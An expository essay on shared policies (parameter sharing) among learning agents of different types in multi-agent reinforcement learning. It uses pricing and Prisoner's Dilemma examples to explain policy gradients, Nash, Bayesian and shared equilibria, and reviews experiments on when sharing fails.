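# Shared policies among learning agents of different types: the equilibria they reach and when sharing fails

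## Background on agents, types, policies and equilibria

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error while other learning agents act in the same environment. The simplest way to build such a system is to give every agent its own neural network. Many researchers instead train one network that all the agents use, which takes less computation. This is usually called parameter sharing, and the network is called a shared policy. Sharing raises few questions if the agents are interchangeable. But agents often differ in their goals or abilities, and then it is less obvious what a single network comes to represent, or whether some agents would do better with a different one.

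### A seller that learns

In an example market, two sellers, A and B, offer the same good, and each must charge either 4 or 6. Each has three loyal customers who buy at either price. Four bargain hunters buy only at 4 and split evenly if both sellers charge that. Making a unit costs A nothing and B 2.

Each seller is an agent whose reward is its profit. Its observation is the information it receives about the situation, such as its own stock and recent sales but not the rival's accounts. Its cost is its type, a private feature that makes one agent differ from another and stays fixed during an episode. An episode is one run of the environment, here a single choice of price by each seller. In longer episodes, an agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

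A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action for each observation. A policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities, and its weights, written θ, determine the rule. Training adjusts the weights. In the family of methods that matters most here, policy gradients, the basic update after taking action *a* on observation *o* is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

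where π is the policy, G is the reward that followed the action, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that the same action becomes more probable. In words: make each action likelier in proportion to what it earned. The logarithm corrects for the fact that a policy tries some actions much more often than others, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, explain in deriving the formula.

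Suppose B's network has a single weight and currently charges 4 half the time, while A charges 6. A price of 4 earns B 14 (seven customers at a margin of 2), and a price of 6 earns it 12 (three customers at a margin of 4). For a policy this simple, the gradient factor is +½ after a low price and −½ after a high one, so the weight moves up by 7 step sizes when B tries the low price and down by 6 when it tries the high one. Over many episodes the weight drifts upwards, making the more profitable low price more likely, although half of the individual updates move it down. Practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, a typical level of reward, from G, which leaves the average direction unchanged. With a baseline of 13, both updates move the weight up by half a step size.

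But A is learning too. If A switches to 4, B's low price earns only 10 while its high price still earns 12, so the same update rule now pushes B toward the high price. Whether a policy is good for one agent depends on the other agents' policies, and game theory provides tools for reasoning about this.

### Equilibria, on two prices

The table gives both profits for each pair of prices, A's first.

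| | B charges 4 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 4 | 20, 10 | 28, 12 |
| A charges 6 | 18, 14 | 18, 12 |

The sellers' interests partly conflict and partly agree, so this is a general-sum game. If one owner held both shops and rewarded each agent with the combined profit, each cell would hold a single number (30, 40, 32 and 30). The sellers would then be playing a common-payoff game, in which all players always receive the same reward. Strictly, general-sum games put no restriction on how rewards relate, so they include common-payoff games as a special case. The distinction matters for shared policies because no agent in a common-payoff game can gain at another's expense.

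A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. In this market, seller A earns more at 4 whatever B does. Given that, B prefers 6, which earns 12 rather than 10, so A at 4 and B at 6 is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, both players betray each other at equilibrium and lose 3 each. They would lose only 1 each if both cooperated, but then either would gain by betraying the other.

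Now let both sellers have a cost of 2.

| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Charge 6 | 12 | 12 |

The game is now symmetric, meaning that a player's profit depends on the two prices and not on which player it is, so one number per cell is enough. In two equilibria, one seller charges 4 and the other charges 6, so the sellers must behave differently even though they are identical. A symmetric equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. This game has a symmetric equilibrium only if the sellers randomise. When each charges 4 or 6 with equal probability, both prices earn 12 on average, so neither seller can earn more by changing its strategy.

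A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy randomises. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. For example, two agents might choose between two actions, with each receiving 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on either action is an equilibrium that gives each agent 10. It is also an equilibrium for each agent to choose by tossing their own fair coin, which gives each an average of 5.

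Real sellers seldom know each other's costs. Suppose that each seller's cost is 0 with probability *r* and otherwise 2, and that each sees only its own. A strategy must now give a price, or a probability of charging each price, for every cost the seller might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in such strategies, where no player of any type can gain by deviating, on average over the types the others might have. A seller with a cost of 0 still always charges 4. For a seller with a cost of 2, charging 4 is more profitable only if the rival charges 4 less than half the time. If *r* is three quarters, the rival charges 4 at least that often, so the seller with a cost of 2 charges 6. If *r* is one quarter and sellers with a cost of 2 always charged 6, a rival would charge 4 only a quarter of the time, and undercutting it would be more profitable. In the symmetric equilibrium,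 a seller with a cost of 2 therefore charges 4 one time in three. Its own cost is the same in both cases, so the equilibrium depends partly on the distribution from which an agent's type is drawn, called its supertype.

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy. It gives the example of a chess contest in which two people each submit an algorithm before a coin toss decides who plays white, so each algorithm has to play well with either colour. In the market, "charge 4 with probability one half" is a mixed strategy of the pricing game, but in the game of policies it is a single move, chosen once, and so counts as a pure strategy. A mixed strategy in the game of policies would mean choosing at random among several different networks before trading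 starts. A shared equilibrium is roughly a shared policy on which a randomly chosen agent cannot improve while the others keep using it. When the paper calls this a pure equilibrium, it means pure in the game of policies, and the policy may still randomise over actions.

### Four ways to arrange the weights

The evidence in later sections compares four arrangements, which the first market, with costs of 0 and 2, can illustrate.

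| Arrangement | Networks | What the two sellers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | One per agent, each with its own weights | A can settle on 4 and B on 6, each learning only from its own sales |
| Type-blind shared policy | One, which receives neither type nor label | Facing the same observation, both must charge 4 with the same probability |
| Shared policy with a label or type | One, with the agent's index or its cost as an extra input | A can charge 4 and B 6, if training finds that solution |
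| Partial sharing | Some weights common, the rest private to an agent or group | Common layers can process market data while private layers set each price |

If both sellers follow a type-blind policy that charges 4 with probability *p*, the equilibrium pair of prices comes up with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. Their expected combined profit is 30 + 12*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 33, compared with 40 at the equilibrium.

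That calculation assumes that the sellers observe the same things, but they usually don't. One network can produce quite different behaviour when its inputs differ, so a seller with a full warehouse and a seller with an empty one can run identical weights and charge different prices. If the network also has a memory, their behaviour will diverge further as their histories do. A type-blind policy only prevents agents with exactly the same past and present observations from having different action probabilities.

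Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy can reproduce any collection of separate policies if every observation includes the agent's index. Because no two agents ever have the same input, the shared policy can act for each agent as its separate policy would. This result concerns what a function can represent, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent every such collection. Albrecht and colleagues warn that in practice the index may not be enough to produce distinct strategies. Unlike an index, a type also carries information about agents that were not in training. For example, a network trained on two sellers with cost as an input can set a price for a third seller whose cost is 1, but an index of 3 would give it no information about that seller.

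### Why people share, and since when

Sharing a policy keeps the number of weights constant as agents are added, whereas with separate policies it grows in proportion to the number of agents. Sharing also gives the learner more data, because every agent's experience updates the same weights. With a hundred agents, one policy trains on the experience of all of them, instead of each agent's policy training only on its own.

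Policy sharing is older than deep learning. Tan (1993) had two simulated hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid, using a table of values instead of a neural network. Hunters that used and updated one common policy learned much faster than independent ones, but they ended up no better. Tan also restricted the method to agents of the same kind. Three decades later, Albrecht and colleagues ran a similar comparison with neural networks on a small foraging task for two agents. The agents shared the policy network, the critic (a second network, used only in training, that estimates future reward), both, or neither. Sharing again reduced the number of steps needed to reach the final level of reward, which was about the same with or without sharing.

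The modern practice of sharing one network among agents dates from 2016. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which built on their *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained one network for a whole team and gave each agent its index as an input so that it could specialise. One of their tasks was a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, can leave a message only by setting a light switch, and must announce when everyone has visited. With three agents, all the learning methods solved it, and sharing made them faster. With four, agents that learned by ordinary trial and error in separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. Sender and receiver must agree on a code for it to be useful, and separate learners struggled to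 arrive at the same one.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) compared a shared policy with separate policies and with a central controller that received every agent's observation and chose every agent's action. The central controller generally did worst. Gupta and colleagues found sharing the most scalable of the three and used it to train 200 pursuers on a grid where a capture needed at least 16 of them. A shared policy can run with any number of agents, but policies they trained on a few agents often failed with more. To train walking robots that carry a load together, they gradually increased the team size from two to ten.

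Both projects involved teams that pursue a common reward, and Gupta and colleagues recommended sharing for agents that are alike. Neither condition holds for the two sellers, who keep their own profits and have different costs. Researchers had nevertheless begun to use shared policies in such markets and economies when Vadori and colleagues asked what kind of equilibrium the agents could be learning. The theoretical part of the answer concerns what the training is meant to reach and whether it gets there. The practical part concerns when agents of different types do worse with one shared network than with separate networks.

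## What a shared policy's training step improves, and the equilibrium it defines

The usual way to train a shared policy is to run every agent on the same weights, apply the policy gradient update to each agent's own observations, actions and rewards, and average the results. Vadori and colleagues found that this pooled update improves the expected reward of one randomly chosen agent, assuming that only that agent changes its policy. But all the agents use the same weights, so their policies all change at once. A step that would benefit one agent if it changed alone can therefore leave all of them worse off.

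### Deriving the pooled update

Suppose that *n* agents play an episode, all using a policy π with weights θ, which takes an agent's observation *o* and its type λ as inputs. Averaged over very many episodes, agent *i*'s contribution to the update is

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid o_t^i, \lambda_i)\; G_t^i\Big]$$

where G is the discounted reward that agent *i* collects from time *t* onwards. The pooled update is the average of these contributions.

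To see what each contribution amounts to, imagine that agent *i* has its own copy of the weights, θ₁, while all the other agents use θ₂. Let Vᵢ(θ₁, θ₂) be agent *i*'s expected reward. The probability of any particular episode is a product of many factors: the chance of the starting types and situations, the chance of each response by the environment, and the probability that each agent's policy gave to each action taken. Only agent *i*'s action probabilities depend on θ₁. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating that sum with respect to θ₁ removes every term except those for agent *i*'s own actions:

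$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_i(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_{\theta_1}(a_t^i \mid o_t^i, \lambda_i)\; G_0^i\Big]$$

Here G₀ is the reward for the whole episode. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and those earlier rewards contribute nothing on average, so the reward from time *t* onwards can take the place of G₀. When both sets of weights equal θ, the right-hand side is exactly agent *i*'s contribution to the pooled update. Each contribution is therefore an own-policy gradient, the direction that raises one agent's reward when only that agent's policy changes. Averaging over the agents gives

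$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i = \nabla_{\theta_1} \hat V(\pi_{\theta_1}, \pi_{\theta_2})\Big|_{\theta_1=\theta_2=\theta}, \qquad \hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

V̂ (V-hat) is the expected reward of a randomly chosen agent that uses π₁ while all the others use π₂. Training on the data of one randomly picked agent would give the same update direction on average, with more noise. Using a critic doesn't change the result either, as Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, which repeats the derivation for simulated currency dealers. A critic only changes how much data the training needs.

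Vadori and colleagues derive this under an assumption they call type-symmetry. An agent's reward must stay the same if the other agents swap their situations, actions and types among themselves, and renumbering all the agents must not change the probabilities of what happens next. Most simple markets satisfy this, since a seller's profit depends on how many rivals charge 4, not on which ones do. A market of ten sellers in which seller 1 competed only with seller 2 would violate it, unless the sellers' types recorded who competed with whom. The algebra above would still work without type-symmetry, using a separate reward function for each agent. Type-symmetry guarantees that two agents with the same supertype and the same policy expect the same reward, so V̂ depends on the mix of supertypes and not on how the agents are numbered.

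Averaging over agents can leave one of them charging a price it would gain by changing. Of the two sellers, A has a cost of 0 and B has a cost of 2. If the rival charges 4 with probability *p*, A gains 10 − 8*p* by charging 4 instead of 6, and B gains 2 − 4*p*. Under a type-blind shared policy, the pooled update follows the average of these gains, 6 − 6*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches 1, so training ends with both sellers charging 4. B then earns 10 and could earn 12 by switching to 6, but A would lose 2 by the same switch, so the average gain from switching is zero. If the network receives the cost as an input, it can learn a different price for each seller. A becomes steadily more likely to charge 4, and once it does so more than half the time, the update pushes B towards 6.

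### A game between two policies

Since V̂ takes two policies, it can serve as the payoff of a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. The player who chooses π₁ receives V̂(π₁, π₂) and the other receives V̂(π₂, π₁). These players are more like the two people in the chess example than the *n* agents. In that example colour is the type, and V̂(π₁, π₂) averages program 1's results as White and as Black against program 2. The contest between programs is therefore symmetric, although White and Black start from different positions.

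A policy π\* is a shared equilibrium if

$$\hat V(\pi, \pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In other words, both players choosing π\* is a symmetric equilibrium of the game with payoff V̂. In an ε-shared equilibrium, a deviation can gain at most ε. The definition holds the supertypes fixed, so a different mix of agents generally has different shared equilibria. When the policy receives the type as an input, shared equilibria are essentially the same as the symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibria of the game among the agents.

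At a shared equilibrium, the pooled update can make no further improvement. But the update can also stop where a large change of policy would help and no small one would, so the point where it stops need not be a shared equilibrium. Whether training settles at all depends on further conditions on the game. Vadori and colleagues stress in their 2022 paper that V̂ describes how the agents learn. All agents start with the same policy, one of them finds a profitable deviation, and then everyone adopts it. No step in this cycle checks whether the deviation is still profitable after that.

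### Why sharing weights does not produce cooperation

One might expect copies of one network to cooperate, since whatever one copy learns to do, the other will do as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this does not follow. Suppose two copies play once. They receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector receives 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. If one copy cooperates with probability *q* and the other with probability *p*, the first expects

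$$u(q, p) = 3qp + 5(1-q)p + (1-q)(1-p) = 1 - q + 4p - qp$$

The own-policy gradient, the derivative with respect to *q* evaluated at *q* = *p*, is −(1 + *p*). This is negative for every *p*, so the pooled update lowers the probability of cooperation until the copies reach the only shared equilibrium, where both always defect and receive 1 each.

If both copies change *p* together, each expects *u*(*p*, *p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*², whose derivative is 3 − 2*p*. This is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so maximising *u*(*p*, *p*) would lead to full cooperation, where each copy receives 3. The two derivatives differ by 4 − *p*, the rate at which one copy's expected reward rises as the other becomes more cooperative. The pooled update omits this term because it weights each copy's actions only by that copy's own reward.

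The omission is visible in individual updates. Suppose the network has a single weight and cooperates half the time. As with seller B, the gradient factor is +½ for cooperation, which the weight favours, and −½ for the other action. The table gives the change in the weight, in units of the step size and averaged over the two copies, when each copy learns from its own reward and when each learns from the sum of both rewards.

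| What the copies do | Own rewards | Summed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1.5 | +3 |
| One cooperates, one defects | −1.25 | 0 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Average over many games | −0.375 | +0.5 |

The middle row, where one copy cooperates and the other defects, comes up in half of all games and determines the outcome. With own rewards, the defector's 5 makes defection more likely, while the cooperator's 0 has no effect. With summed rewards, both copies learn from a 5, so the update toward defection and the update toward cooperation cancel.

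*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) proposes a solution concept that corresponds to moving both copies together. In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers deviating alone. In a "co-action equilibrium", players in a symmetric game assume that the others, being equally rational, will arrive at the same strategy, so they choose the strategy that is best when everyone uses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they therefore cooperate. People can dispute whether separate human players are entitled to that assumption, but it is true for two copies of one network. The standard update does not use it.

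Copies that move together may still do best by cooperating only some of the time. If the lone defector received 10 instead of 5, the best shared policy would be to cooperate with probability 2/3. Each copy would then average about 3.67, compared with 3 if they always cooperated.

### Training choices that change the direction

With any number of agents, each agent's reward depends on its own policy and on everyone else's. Write ∇ᵢVⱼ for the effect on agent *j*'s reward of changing agent *i*'s weights. If all the agents move together, the gradient of their average reward is

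$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j \nabla_i V_j$$

Whenever each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment, the pooled update keeps only the terms in which *i* and *j* are the same agent. This arrangement is common. Of the three methods that Gupta and colleagues compared, only parameter sharing did not require agents to share a reward, and Vadori and colleagues relied on that feature to train competing merchants with one network.

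Multiplying each agent's actions by everyone's total reward restores all the missing terms, and the pooled update becomes exactly the gradient of the average reward. Giving each agent a fraction *c* of credit for another's reward restores them in part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the update then follows −(1 + *p*) + *c*(4 − *p*). The copies end up defecting when *c* is below one quarter and cooperating when it is above two thirds. In between, they settle on a mixture. When *c* is one half, for example, they cooperate two times in three.

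An evolution strategy improves a policy without using the formula for the gradient. It adds random noise to the weights, measures how much reward the altered weights earn, and moves towards the alterations that did well. If all the copies run on the altered weights, the measured reward includes the effect of the other copies changing too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leads to cooperation, even if only one copy's own reward counts. If only one copy runs on the altered weights, the method estimates the own-policy gradient and leads to defection. Perturbation methods can therefore be used to seek an equilibrium too. *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (2024) reports that an earlier method by Bichler and colleagues converged to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in a wide variety of symmetric auctions, where a bidder's payoff jumps at the bid that starts to win.

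A similar choice arises when evolving teams of robots. A mutation changes every member of a team of clones but only one member of a mixed team. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared teams with identical and differing controllers in a simulated foraging task, with selection of either successful individuals or successful teams. The best of the four combinations depended on how much cooperation the task required.

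In a common-payoff game, the pooled update points in the same direction as the gradient when all copies move together. Every agent receives the same reward V, so the pooled update is the average of the ∇ᵢV and the joint gradient is their sum. The sum is *n* times the average, which amounts to a larger step size. For example, if both prisoners receive the combined payoff, the own-policy gradient is 3 − 2*p* and the joint one is 2(3 − 2*p*). The agents' incentives therefore never move the shared weights in the opposite direction from the team's, though the team may still miss its best outcome.

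### Experiments in social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The calculation above covers a single encounter. In repeated encounters, cooperation can be an equilibrium because other agents may punish a defection later. A player using the "grim trigger" strategy, for example, cooperates until someone defects and never cooperates again. If both players follow it and future rewards matter enough, neither gains by defecting. Repeated games can thus have both cooperative and uncooperative shared equilibria, and experiments are needed to find out which one training reaches.

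Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tested this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, using policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that depended only on the previous round. Such policies can still express grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Under policy-gradient self-play, cooperation emerged reliably only when it was the better choice regardless of what the other player did, that is, when the game was no longer a dilemma. By contrast, people do learn to cooperate under comparable conditions. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that constant defection is the easier equilibrium to reach because far more starting points lead to it than to strategies that sustain cooperation.

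Large language models start differently, because they have learned from human text and often cooperate before any such training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), models played ten-round games against themselves, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and with neutral names for the two actions. When each player learned from its own reward, models from several families began above the reward for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In one set of runs with three random seeds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 ended at 1.0 a round every time, although it also trained against earlier versions of itself. Making the length of the games random, so that players could not count on a last round in which defection would go unpunished, made no difference.

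The same study includes a bargaining game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player has private information about which of them values the coins more, and they exchange messages before proposing a split. Players trained on their own rewards told each other the truth and then each claimed all the coins, which earned them 27.5 a round. Players trained on summed rewards gave the coins to whoever valued them more and earned 49.9, close to the maximum of 50. But when these cooperative players met the selfish ones, they earned 17.5 and the selfish players earned 50.6. Training on summed rewards had produced a good joint policy that was not an equilibrium, so a partner with different training could exploit it.

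Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, which restores the missing term conditionally. It rewards an action that benefits the other player if the agent has done well in recent rounds, and penalises it if the agent has done badly. The resulting models cooperated with copies of themselves, earning 2.96 a round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and largely withstood exploitation. In Trust-and-Split they earned 26.2 against selfish players, who earned 30.0. The method needs both players' rewards during training. Two of eight runs still ended in selfish play.

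In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied larger groups in nine grid games for two to seven agents. They trained one shared network with PPO, a policy gradient method, and varied how much credit each agent received for the others' rewards, from 0 (only its own reward) to 1 (a common reward). The table gives the mean return in five of the games.

| Game | The dilemma | Credit 0 | Credit 0.5 | Credit 1 |
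|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the other player's coin earns 1 and costs them 2 | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Apples regrow more slowly when few are left | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Iron needs one miner, and the richer gold needs several | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens triple when an agent gives them away | 105 | 299 | 505 |

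Training each agent on its own reward produced the worst result in all nine games. When Guo and colleagues gave the agents separate networks, the training curves were essentially identical to those with a shared network, which is direct evidence that sharing the weights neither caused nor cured the selfish behaviour. The results depended on which rewards each agent learned from. A common reward was not always best, and in Clean Up it earned barely half as much as partial credit. The gradient of the common reward points in the right direction on average, but with seven agents contributing to one total, it is hard to learn whose action earned what. Guo and colleagues think that some individual reward eases this problem.

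In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents on a grid each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector received 1 + *D* and a lone cooperator −*D*, with *D* between 0.1 and 0.4. In a single encounter the own-policy gradient would be −*D*, so the simple prediction is defection. But the agents, which learned from their own rewards, often kept cooperating if they explored little during training, meaning they rarely took actions that the network rated as worse. Cooperation declined as exploration or *D* increased.

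The derivation does not strictly apply here, because the agents repeatedly met the same neighbours and could respond to their last moves, and because they learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, partly because cooperation was less sensitive to exploration when they split the agents at random into ten groups with a network each. But those groups cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to locate the point of collapse using a cooperation rate of 55% for the single network and 15% for the ten. Their results are consistent with a single network making cooperation more fragile, but also with it making cooperation easier to establish, perhaps because all the neighbours learn the same way of responding. Cooperation in the single network stayed stable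 as exploration increased when the network also received the current level of exploration and the stage of training as inputs, so at least part of the collapse came from missing information rather than from sharing itself.

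## How differences between agents are represented, and which equilibrium follows

At a shared equilibrium, a randomly chosen agent cannot improve on the shared policy while the others keep using it. The network's input determines which policies it can express, and therefore which improvements are possible. The same game can therefore have different shared equilibria depending on whether the network receives an agent label, a type or neither.

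### No information about the agent

The cost of a missing input is easiest to see when the agents do not affect one another. Suppose that each agent picks a number *a* and receives the reward −(*a* − *t*)², where *t* is its type. For 70% of agents *t* is 0, and for the other 30% it is 1. Every agent would do best to pick its own *t*, but a type-blind policy has to pick one number for all of them. The average reward is

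$$-\big[0.7\,a^2 + 0.3\,(1-a)^2\big]$$

and its derivative is 2(0.3 − *a*), so the pooled update moves *a* to 0.3 and stops. At that point, each agent with *t* = 0 would gain by lowering *a* and each agent with *t* = 1 would gain by raising it. The pull upwards is stronger per agent (1.4 against 0.6) but comes from fewer agents, so the two cancel. The majority loses 0.09 each and the minority 0.49, which averages 0.21. A policy that sees the type can pick 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and loses nothing.

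A policy that picked 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise would produce the right proportions of each number, but often for the wrong agents, and the average loss would double to 0.42. The best type-blind policy is therefore to pick 0.3 every time. This is a shared equilibrium among type-blind policies, although every agent would gain by deviating if it could act on its own type.

A network can sometimes work out a type that it does not receive. If the agents choose repeatedly, and the network has a memory and sees past rewards, a first choice of 0.3 reveals the type, because the loss is 0.09 for one group and 0.49 for the other. The network can then pick the right number from the second choice onwards. A first choice of 0.5 would reveal nothing, because the loss would be 0.25 for both groups. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a network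 with memory that trains on many tasks with a hidden parameter learns to estimate that parameter during an episode.

### Labels, and agents with different inputs and actions

The usual label is a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in the agent's position and 0 everywhere else. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, appends this vector to every observation so that agents sharing a network can take on different roles.

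A shared policy needs no agent labels if no two agents can ever receive the same observation, because each observation then identifies the agent that received it. This is true of sellers whose observations include their shop's address. In any other game, adding each agent's index to its observations has the same effect. Terry and colleagues use this to prove that one shared policy with such labels can reproduce any collection of separate policies.

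They describe this as a proof that labels allow convergence to optimal policies. But the proof shows only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it, as later experiments with small games illustrate. In a general-sum game, an agent's best policy also depends on what the others do, so "the optimal policy for each agent" is undefined until the others' policies are fixed.

Sharing a network raises a practical problem when agents have observations of different sizes or different numbers of actions, because a network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Terry and colleagues pad shorter observations with zeros to match the longest. For actions, one option is to give the network an output for every action that any agent can take, and to ignore those the current agent lacks. If one agent has three actions and another has five different ones, this requires eight outputs. A more compact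 option is to provide only as many outputs as the largest set of actions, here five, and to have the first agent use three of them. The same output then stands for different actions depending on the agent, so the network's input must identify the agent.

Terry and colleagues tried these methods on five games from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, in which the agents observe images. They added a chequered pattern to the images, added an entirely black or white layer, inverted the colours, or left the images unmarked. The marks distinguished types of agent, such as knights and archers, rather than individuals. They then tuned the training settings and the marking together and retrained the ten best combinations for each game.

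The best marking depended heavily on the game. In Prospector, where bankers and prospectors have different observations and actions, the three best combinations all used the black or white layer and earned between 29 and 40. No other marking earned more than 12.2. In Entombed Cooperative, which has two identical agents, six of the ten best combinations left the images unmarked. In Pong, even the best combination averaged −18.5 against the game's built-in opponent, where −21 is the worst possible score, so the Pong results are weak evidence about marking. The Prospector result shows that padding and marking can work together. But the experiments did not test separate networks, so they cannot show whether sharing was better. Terry and colleagues also found a software bug that could delay observations by one frame. They thought it unlikely to have mattered and did not repeat the runs.

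### Why labelled shared equilibria are Nash equilibria

Vadori and colleagues (2022) prove that when each agent's type is its index, the shared equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria of the underlying game, in which each agent *i* chooses its own policy πᵢ and receives its own expected reward.

To show that every Nash equilibrium is a shared equilibrium, let π be the shared policy that follows πᵢ whenever it receives label *i*. Suppose a randomly chosen agent could raise its expected reward, V̂, by switching to another shared policy, π′, while the others kept to π. Since V̂ is an average over all the agents, at least one of them would gain by being the only one to switch, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium.

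For the converse, suppose that π is a shared equilibrium but that agent *j* could gain an amount δ by switching to another policy, η. Let π′ be the shared policy that follows η for label *j* and π for every other label. Only agent *j* behaves differently under π′, so

$$\hat V(\pi', \pi) - \hat V(\pi, \pi) = \frac{\delta}{n} > 0$$

which is impossible if π is a shared equilibrium.

The division by *n* matters when training only gets close to an equilibrium. In an ε-shared equilibrium, a randomly chosen agent can gain at most ε on average, but one agent might still gain up to *n* times ε. With 100 agents and an ε of 0.1, one agent could gain 10 if the other 99 could gain nothing.

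When the two sellers with costs of 0 and 2 shared a type-blind policy, both ended up charging 4, because switching to 6 would raise B's profit by 2 but lower A's by the same amount. If the policy receives a type label, it can switch B alone to 6, which raises V̂ by 1. The only shared equilibrium is then the Nash equilibrium, in which A charges 4 and B charges 6.

The proof of the converse needs π′ to exist, so the network must be able to change its behaviour for one label without changing it for any other. A type-blind policy cannot do this. In the example with 70% and 30% of agents, no type-blind policy moves one group to its best number without moving the other group. Showing that a Nash equilibrium is a shared equilibrium requires less, because the network only has to be able to represent the equilibrium.

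Providing the right input does not ensure that the condition holds. Suppose three equally common types, 0, ½ and 1, have best numbers 0, 1 and 0, with the same squared loss as before. A very simple network might only be able to compute *a* = *b* + *wt*, a straight line in the type. Because the best numbers rise and then fall by the same amount, the best line is flat, and the network outputs ⅓ for every type. Its average loss is 2/9, the same as a type-blind policy's, even though it sees every agent's type. Larger networks can represent the peak in the middle, but all types share their weights, so a training step that improves behaviour for one type usually changes it for others.

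### Types drawn from supertypes

A label only identifies an agent. In their simulated currency market, Vadori and colleagues instead provide the network with features that affect a dealer's goals or what it can do. A dealer's type includes its risk aversion, how much it values profit compared with market share, and which clients it can trade with.

At the start of each episode, an agent draws its type from its supertype, a probability distribution over types. A supertype might specify a risk aversion between 0 and 1 and a 50% chance of being connected to each client. Several agents can have the same supertype, which Vadori and colleagues describe as a template for cloning agents. Labeling each agent with its index is the special case in which every agent has its own supertype and always draws its index as its type.

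If the network receives the type, the argument about labels still works, with types in place of agents. If agents of one type could gain by acting differently, a shared policy that changed its behaviour for that type alone would raise V̂ by the gain multiplied by how often agents draw the type. So at a shared equilibrium no type can gain by acting differently, and since all agents use the same strategy, the equilibrium is a symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

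Vadori and colleagues assume that two agents with the same type and history should have the same action probabilities. This symmetry suits a model of many similar traders, but it can prevent identical agents from dividing up the work. When both sellers have a cost of 2, adding a label for each seller to the policy's input permits all three of the market's equilibria, including the two in which the sellers charge different prices. If the cost is the only input, the sellers have to randomise. The table compares the shared equilibria for each input.

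| Input | Costs of 0 and 2 | Both costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both charge 4 | Both randomise |
| Label | A charges 4, B charges 6 | One charges 4 and the other 6, or both randomise |
| Type (the cost) | A charges 4, B charges 6 | Both randomise |

### Agents that do not know the distribution of types

In a standard Bayesian game, as Garrido-Merchán defines it, the players all know the probability of each combination of types (the common prior), and each combines this with its own type to judge what types the others are likely to have. Vadori and colleagues do not assume that agents know anyone's supertype, including their own. The distribution of supertypes instead affects the policy through training, because the network plays against rivals of each type as often as they occur, and the update favours actions that earn more on average against that mixture.

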